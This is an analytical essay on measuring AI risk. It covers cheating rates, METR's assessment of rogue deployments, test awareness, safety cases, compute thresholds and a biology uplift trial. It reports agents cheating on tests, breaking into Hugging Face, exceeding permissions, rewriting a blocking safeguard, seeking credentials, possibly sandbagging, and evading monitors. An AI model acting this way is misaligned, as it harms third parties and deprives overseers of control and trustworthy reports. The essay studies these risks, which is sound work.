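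Comparing models of the same generation removes some of this confusion. OpenAI gave its office-work test to three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol. Luna scores lowest and Sol highest on OpenAI's test of professional medical advice. The rate of harmful outcomes on the office-work test was 19.7 per cent for Luna, 13.5 per cent for Terra and 18.8 per cent for Sol, so it did not rise or fall steadily with the medical score.

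AISI's research on cheating also shows no obvious trend. AISI looked for models that broke the rules of hacking tests or used shortcuts to avoid the intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first figure comes from 475 runs, and if the other samples were about as large, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. GPT-5.5 cheated about as often as Sol but never completed a supply-chain attack, so a model's rate of one kind of misbehaviour is a poor guide to its rate of another.

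### Fewer attempts, more damage

Models could become less prone to misbehave and still become more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic describing Mythos Preview as the "best-aligned model that we have released to date". Anthropic also thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of the company's earlier models. Both can be true because a more skilful model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

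OpenAI's largest test provides a rough illustration. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and simulated how Sol and Astra would have continued each one. An automated monitor graded the results for misalignment from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI reports 73 flags at level 3 or above for Sol (0.135 per cent of tasks) and 34 for Astra (0.063 per cent).

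If one in ten of Sol's flagged actions would have done real damage, and Astra's greater skill raised this to one in two, harmful actions would rise from about 7 to 17 even though attempts had halved. These rates are invented. Real ones are needed to tell whether the risk has risen or fallen, and neither a propensity curve nor a capability curve can provide them.

The halving may be partly an artefact. The monitor flagged misalignment based on the reasoning that the models write out before they act, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the monitor could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. The decoy result doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI could check whether an attack had taken place. Not every kind of flag became rarer, since Astra went looking for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

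### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on earlier OpenAI models misbehaved on a large scale outside a simulation. Between 11 and 13 July, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably agents from one of its own hacking tests, and it later confirmed this.

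OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. About 1,200 agents were working on the test, each supposedly isolated from the rest, but they found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI traces the incident to some especially difficult problems that the agents were trying to solve. METR inferred from the agents' reasoning and behaviour that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

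Hundreds of agents worked towards the same unauthorised end, which doesn't look like a hot mess. That end was close to a good score, which training rewards, so the case resembles the exception that Hägele and colleagues make for badly chosen rewards. But the 700 agents weren't independent cases. They could read one another's messages, so a few might have started the attack and drawn in the rest.

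The incident can't show whether misaligned behaviour grows with capability, because no weaker model faced the same test with the same opportunity. It does refute the claim that agents seriously misbehave only when researchers build a situation to provoke it, since OpenAI wanted these agents to solve hacking problems and did not want them to attack another company.

In the same month, AISI had its own incident in which agents acted against real targets. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison of the two models would also need the number of runs each model had.

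### Whether the motive matters

Summerfield and colleagues had warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) against reading too much into episodes like these. They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when striking stories about a few animals led researchers to overestimate what they had found. They argue that much of the AI research also relies on anecdotes and lacks control conditions, which would show how often a system does the same thing when the supposed motive is absent.

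The Hugging Face attack is an anecdote in this sense, although a very large one. AISI's supply-chain test addresses more of the complaint, because it compared three models over many runs and varied the instructions. Apollo's test also had a control. Astra produced 17 false labels in 10,000 runs when the prompt didn't explain that inaccurate data would cause harm, and none in 20,000 runs when it did.

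A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the agents had aims of their own. On this view, developers had trained the agents by trial and error to solve hacking problems, and when given another, they reused tactics that had worked before, including on targets they should have left alone. The circumstances of the AISI incident fit this view well. OpenAI notes that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found their behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had deliberately put them online and disabled their safeguards. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI's own explanation is that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given.

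The usual reply is that the harm doesn't depend on the motive. Hugging Face had to remove the intruders whether they wanted something or were only repeating what training had taught them. The sceptic is also describing misalignment as this debate uses the term, because an agent that will attack strangers to get a good score is pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend.

The reply is right about harm that has already happened, but predicting future behaviour depends heavily on the motive. If agents overreach because their instructions leave a gap, closing the gap should nearly end the overreach, as it did when AISI's rewritten instructions reduced 60 cases to 2. If they had a hidden long-term aim, clear instructions might change their behaviour only while someone was checking. Overreach also tends to end with the task, since an agent trying to pass a test has little use for power afterwards.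 In Carlsmith's terms, overreach could easily lead to Damage but is less likely to lead to Disempowerment.

Most of the evidence so far fits overreach better. OpenAI attributes the typical case to eagerness to finish the job and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Its monitor reserves level 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it gave neither model that grade in the 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from unreviewed code. When a safeguard blocked this, Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again.

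That example is only partly reassuring. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, a system will remove obstacles to whatever it is trying to do. Astra removed a safeguard for that reason, though it was only trying to please the user. As people assign longer and more important tasks, an overeager agent will run into more safeguards and have more time to get past them.

### When the model recognises a test

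Nearly all these rates come from tests, and newer models seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of its samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent with maximum reasoning. In the simulated coding tasks, which look much more like ordinary work, the rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol. If this continues, measurements of propensity will become less reliable as capability rises and people want them more.

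Test awareness can make a result less alarming, since a model may attack a target only because it has worked out that the target is fake. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the test that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 29.2 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is safe only if its beliefs are accurate. In some earlier incidents, models from other companies stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then took unauthorised action in it.

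Awareness of being tested weakens reassuring results too, because a model may behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched. OpenAI tried to allow for this by excluding the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The exclusion accounts for awareness that appears in written reasoning, but OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, so its written reasoning is a less complete record of what it has detected.

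*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could be faking its good behaviour, and that even if it isn't, it could pass many of the published tests without being better aligned. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as an improvement may be a warning sign. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is very worried that Astra is already covertly underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes.

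We can work out how much awareness would be needed to explain a good result away. Let m be the rate of misbehaviour in a test, and let a be the share of runs in which the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. If its behaviour in the other runs is typical, its real rate is

m / (1 − a).

If a is one half, the real rate is twice the measured one. On Apollo's data-labelling task, that would raise Astra's rate only from 0.17 to 0.34 per cent. For Astra's real rate to match Sol's 36 per cent, a would have to be about 99.5 per cent. It could be that high even though Astra mentions being tested about half the time, because Apollo ran the same scenario thousands of times, and a model that can recognise a scenario as a test once can probably do so almost every time. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing, the low rates were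 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work. OpenAI's coding simulation is already fairly hard to tell apart. A language model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 50 per cent. However, serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work, so even a very large test can miss the worst kind. Even if the monitor catches every level 4 case, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents did a million such tasks a day would have about 55 cases a day.

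## Control, and who has to prove what as scores rise

A capable system with harmful aims still has to get past the people and software guarding against it. To find out how likely these safeguards are to stop it, someone has to inspect them inside the AI companies.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then published a joint report on all four.

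### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). These closely match capability, propensity and opportunity in the locksmith example.

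To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Hiding from an employer depends on these weaker skills, but most benchmarks test the stronger ones, so the risk can't be read from a chart of benchmark scores.

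METR judged motive mainly from real incidents and the incentives that training creates, giving little weight to propensity benchmarks or to scenarios that researchers had built to provoke misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to hide the evidence. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The motive to finish a task is modest, though it could be enough for a small rogue deployment, since an agent might start unapproved copies of itself to get a job done.

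As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality and a capable intruder could disable or fool it. The main protection was that the models could do hard tasks only by reasoning in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. A METR researcher who spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue agent got past the existing monitors, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A model can't keep its notes private, as the researcher did, if it has to write them where the company can see them.

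METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company was determined to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Readable reasoning may already provide less protection than it did, because OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning.

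### What the companies could hold back

METR acknowledges the limits of the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving the release of its information, and the public would never have known that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. To stay on good terms with the companies, METR avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the joint report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

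These concessions probably affect the reassuring half of the conclusion more than the worrying half, because companies have a reason to remove facts that make their safeguards look bad. METR still concluded that agents could start a small rogue deployment, even though companies could have used the concessions to soften that claim. Outsiders have to take more on trust when METR says that the agents couldn't have kept a large one going.

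METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report on several companies seems to have appeared by late November. Its reviews from October and November cover only Anthropic, and were done on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access but was heavily redacted. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk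 giving other developers a roadmap. He may be right, but then the public has to accept a safety claim from evaluators who can't show their evidence.

### Subtracting control from capability

METR's expectation about rogue deployments is a version of a common worry, that capability is growing faster than people's ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this "capability-control gap" as

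G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, institutions and governments to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, G increases.

The two quantities have no common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. Treating them as comparable can be badly misleading. For example, the best score on Epoch AI's index might rise from 130 to 150 while the share of harmful attempts that monitors catch rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

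| Scale chosen for the index | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 0.65, then 0.75 | 0.60, then 0.75 | 0.05, then 0: it closes |
| 100 to 200 | 0.30, then 0.50 | 0.60, then 0.75 | −0.30, then −0.25: it widens |

The same facts can show control catching up with capability or falling behind it, depending on where someone sets the zero point. Anyone who plots both lines on one chart has chosen a zero point, usually without saying so.

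Even a properly measured gap would not settle whether an arrangement is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a widening gap can stay within a safe margin for some time, while a constant gap may describe an arrangement that was already unsafe. In a single total, improvements in one area could also mask a serious weakness in another. Sienicki and Sienicki would normally assess each way of failing separately, and METR's approach is closer to this. Evaluators can answer whether a given group of agents could hide from a given investigation, and they can ask again when the next model arrives.

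Human review needs the same kind of scrutiny. Sienicki and Sienicki say a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A company that doubles its agents' output but keeps the same reviewers halves the human time available for each piece of work, even if the official procedure hasn't changed.

### The inability argument

For most of the history of AI, there was a simple reason not to worry that a system would kill everyone, which was that no system could. This is the inability argument. It needs no theory of what AI systems want and no inspection of anyone's monitoring. If H is the catastrophe and C the capability it requires, then

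P(H) ≤ P(C),

so someone who gives the capability a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing can't consistently put the risk any higher than that.

A capability curve can at most defeat this argument for safety; it cannot show on its own that a system is dangerous. Once the capability clearly exists, P(C) is close to 1, and the inequality only limits the risk to at most 100 per cent. The actual risk might still be tiny. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that a system would make a catastrophic attempt, and a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards would then fail, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is lower than the old ceiling. But that estimate relies on two probabilities that are much harder to measure than a test score.

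The curve also has to measure the right capability. High scores on well-specified programming tasks don't refute the claim that a system is bad at stealth. METR's judgement that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment robust is a narrower inability argument, and it was compatible with those agents completing weeks of software work.

An inability argument can also fail because the test stops working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had hit their ceiling, and there may be no harder ones for a new model to fail. Kinniment and colleagues, in their title, describe relevant capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". If capabilities are getting harder to measure, inability is harder to demonstrate,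 even if the claim of rapid improvement turns out to be exaggerated.

### What has to take its place

Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) applies the idea to advanced AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make. Rising capability doesn't affect them all in the same way.

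| Argument | Claim | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | It eventually becomes false. |
| Control | The system couldn't do so given the measures around it. | The system may get better at evading the measures, though AI can also help run them. |
| Trustworthiness | The system could do so but won't. | Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the system is better at pretending. |
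| Deference | AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe. | Better advisers become available, but someone has to establish that they are trustworthy. |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on the later arguments as systems become more powerful.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's models might take misaligned actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They put the risk from models released by the summer of 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice, before it was obliged to make such an argument. According to the report, the relevant commitments in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, apply to future models that pass a capability threshold.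 Below the threshold, the policy in effect accepts a model's lack of dangerous capabilities as a sufficient argument for safety.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and sent METR an unredacted copy. The report's case depended partly on tests of whether the model was aligned, which is a trustworthiness argument, and partly on security and monitoring, which is a control argument. METR's review also used some evidence about the model's ability. METR (2026) lists its own measurement of the model's time horizon among its sources, so a point on the time-horizon chart was an input to a safety assessment.

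METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it called several claims supporting Anthropic's argument weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, so METR suspected they could have missed more.

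METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible harm. It is weaker evidence against a model that is waiting for a chance to commit sabotage, because such a model would also have caused no major incident in those weeks. A developer can't use this kind of evidence to justify a release, because it only becomes available after the release.

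METR was harsher about another argument from the same month, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people were using the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do such research in key fields.

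So Anthropic had reached what METR considered the right answer without adequately supporting it, and an inability argument provided the missing support. That argument won't be available for a model that passes the tests.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 version described this level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

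OpenAI had said that it no longer had a convincing inability argument for Astra. This meant that its evidence could not rule out a dangerous capability, which is a weaker claim than that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI later decided that Astra had reached the level, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), so the suspicion about capability was correct. But neither the earlier statement nor the announcement answered whether Astra would attack anyone unprompted or whether the safeguards would hold.

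The same distinction applies to safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a general way around its protections. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI wasn't able to verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release, but adds that this doesn't show it was dangerous. One can agree with the article's complaint about who gets to decide and still think GPT-5.5 was probably safe.

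Between "shown to be safe" and "shown to be dangerous" there is a lot of room. Suppose the first requires a risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and the second a risk above one half. A system with a risk of 1 per cent meets neither standard, and what people should do about it depends on the stakes. If delaying the system costs K, the catastrophe costs L, and the delay would prevent it, then delay is worthwhile when the risk p satisfies

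p > K / L.

If the catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as the delay, a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 justifies waiting. So a government could reasonably stop a release it thinks is almost certainly harmless. This is the best argument for making developers prove safety rather than making critics prove danger, and it depends on the size of the possible loss.

It doesn't follow that every system without a proof of safety should wait, since nobody can rule out that even a spreadsheet program will contribute to a disaster. The rule needs some estimate of p, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates applies here too. A delay may also fail to prevent the harm, for instance if a less careful company releases a similar model a month later. A capability curve can help identify which systems to consider delaying, because those that plainly lack the ability to cause the harm can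 be released. For the others, somebody still has to argue about aims and safeguards.

### Ten to the twenty-five

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold for AI capability. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It doesn't ban the model, but the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

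The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks despite its training compute. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and numbers of users, and can change the threshold.

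Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticised such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and developers can improve a model after training, or let it do more computation when it answers, without adding much to the total the law counts. She also found no scientific justification for the thresholds governments had chosen.

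Epoch AI's estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year for the same capability shows how quickly a fixed line can go out of date. A capability that took 10^25 operations to produce would, three years later, take about

10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22,

which is less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so the line also catches more and more models that are nowhere near the most advanced. Hooker suggests thresholds that move with the field and take account of several measures of risk.

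Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and shouldn't by itself determine what precautions a developer takes. But regulators can measure it easily and estimate it before training starts. An airport metal detector is a similar filter. It can't detect hostile intent, and nearly everyone who sets it off is carrying something harmless, such as keys.

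Suppose that 2 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 20 models, including both dangerous ones. Eighteen of the flagged models are harmless, so the threshold would be a terrible basis for a ban. But it is a good way to decide which models to inspect, because it saves 80 inspections and misses neither dangerous model. The reply to Hooker works as long as crossing the threshold leads only to an inspection.

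Her criticism is harder to answer for models that fall below the compute threshold. If one of the two dangerous models had been small, the threshold would have missed it, and a developer might even have cited its low compute as evidence of safety. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if someone notices them first. A threshold can be a decent trigger for scrutiny, but falling below it is very weak evidence that a model is safe, and that evidence gets weaker as software improves.

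### When a company reaches its own line

Companies also set thresholds for themselves, and measure capability more directly than the EU does. Anthropic has one for the effect of AI on its own research, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up the work enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. This design is sensible because it ties the threshold to safeguards, without treating the doubled pace as a harm in itself.

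In August 2026 Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but its range of plausible values was so wide that nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below 2. The philosopher Toby Ord gets about 1.4 by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from a larger training run. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading its assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold. When a threshold is precise but the measurement is very imprecise, a company has a good deal of discretion over when its own obligations begin.

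METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These findings are consistent because a warning threshold should come well before the danger. Crossing one doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous, but the company then owes people a better argument that the risk is low, as well as better protection.

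Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and its expectations for its next models. McCandlish had promised a report on new safety measures and on where the company stands relative to its policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in the filing only that it is evaluating the implications.

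## Dangers that need no misaligned aims

Anthropic also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They concern what people might do with its models, so they would matter even if no model had aims of its own. Two other dangers also don't depend on the disputed claims about what aims training produces. People could gradually lose influence to machines that follow instructions, and an unreliable system could do harm when people put it in charge of something important. The argument for each of these three dangers needs other premises in place of the one about aims, and a capability curve supports only some of them.

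### When a person supplies the aim

A catastrophe through misuse requires five things.

| Step | What has to be true | What a capability curve adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Some model can help with the science that a weapon requires. | Direct evidence, if the tests cover that science |
| Willing actor | Someone wants to cause mass death and makes a serious attempt. | Nothing |
| Access | That person can use the model without its safeguards getting in the way. | Very little |
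| Uplift | The model makes success more likely than a search engine and textbooks would. | Indirect evidence |
| Weak defence | Controls on materials, police work and medicine fail to stop or contain the attack. | Very little, since better models may also help defenders |

Suppose that N groups a year make a serious attempt and that a share *a* of them have access to the model. Each would succeed with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and defences fail with probability b. The expected number of extra successful attacks in a year is

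N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × b.

The uplift, p₁ − p₀, is the only factor that a capability curve helps much to estimate. If nobody tries to cause harm, or nobody dangerous has access to the model, the product is zero no matter how high the model scores.

A chart of training compute or chatbots' scores could miss the AI systems most relevant to biological risk, because that risk depends partly on particular capabilities. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that models trained on genomes have designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and that a fairly small model can do such work. The Greek news site enikos.gr relays a *New York Times* analysis in which Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but thinks specialised models could change this.

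There is some evidence that people may be willing to use AI to develop biological weapons. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists this year who were using its models for research that could contribute to such weapons. Some requests about pathogens apparently came from state laboratories. That doesn't prove anyone was building a weapon, since people also study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines. Anthropic describes the risk as low in probability and high in impact. By contrast, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

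A model that helps a would-be poisoner is doing what its user intends, so making models more obedient to users would increase this danger. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection to treating biological risk as an AI alignment problem. They describe AI as an amplifier of risks that societies already neglect. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments still have not paid for most of it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the weakness in the last row of the table has nothing to do with AI, and governments could fix it without waiting for better models.

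Governments have begun to strengthen biosecurity. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Britain has set up a laboratory for AI and biosecurity with £100 million of public money. Researchers at RAND warn that no single safeguard will be enough, but MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider the existing measures sufficient.

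### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about uplift comes from a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence.

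Participants were told what they had to achieve but not how, and had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one used in gene therapy. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

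The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the null result can show

Before the trial, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the sequence. The prediction for the AI group was much too high. If each of the 77 people in that group had had a 27 per cent chance, the probability of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25 (27/12), and the trial can't exclude that, because the interval for the ratio between the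 groups goes up to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. A null result therefore had a 64 per cent chance if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95 per cent chance if AI did nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should move to odds of 2 to 3 for a doubling from the null result alone. The AI group's slightly lower completion rate justifies moving somewhat further, but the trial does not refute a doubling.

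Drawing conclusions about the models of 2026 is even harder. One of the trial's researchers writes for METR that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Trials this thorough will nearly always describe models that developers have already replaced, so he proposes running them twice a year.

A newer model's gain of a few points on a virology troubleshooting test is weak evidence of uplift. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet participants had little success in the laboratory.

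Better models might help novices who were held back by bad advice, but better advice won't fix clumsy hands. To find out what held the novices back, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis had credited 56 AI users with requesting the right materials. Many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both a correct combination and a correct method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29.

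Much of the failure therefore came from a step that people do on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. This makes greater uplift in a new trial more likely, but they tested the newer models' advice without having people follow it. The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest, in which case correcting everyone else's choice of DNA would not have given them a 41 per cent success rate.

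Even a lack of laboratory skill may be a smaller obstacle than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. However, very few completed all three core tasks, and Hong and colleagues did not require them to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

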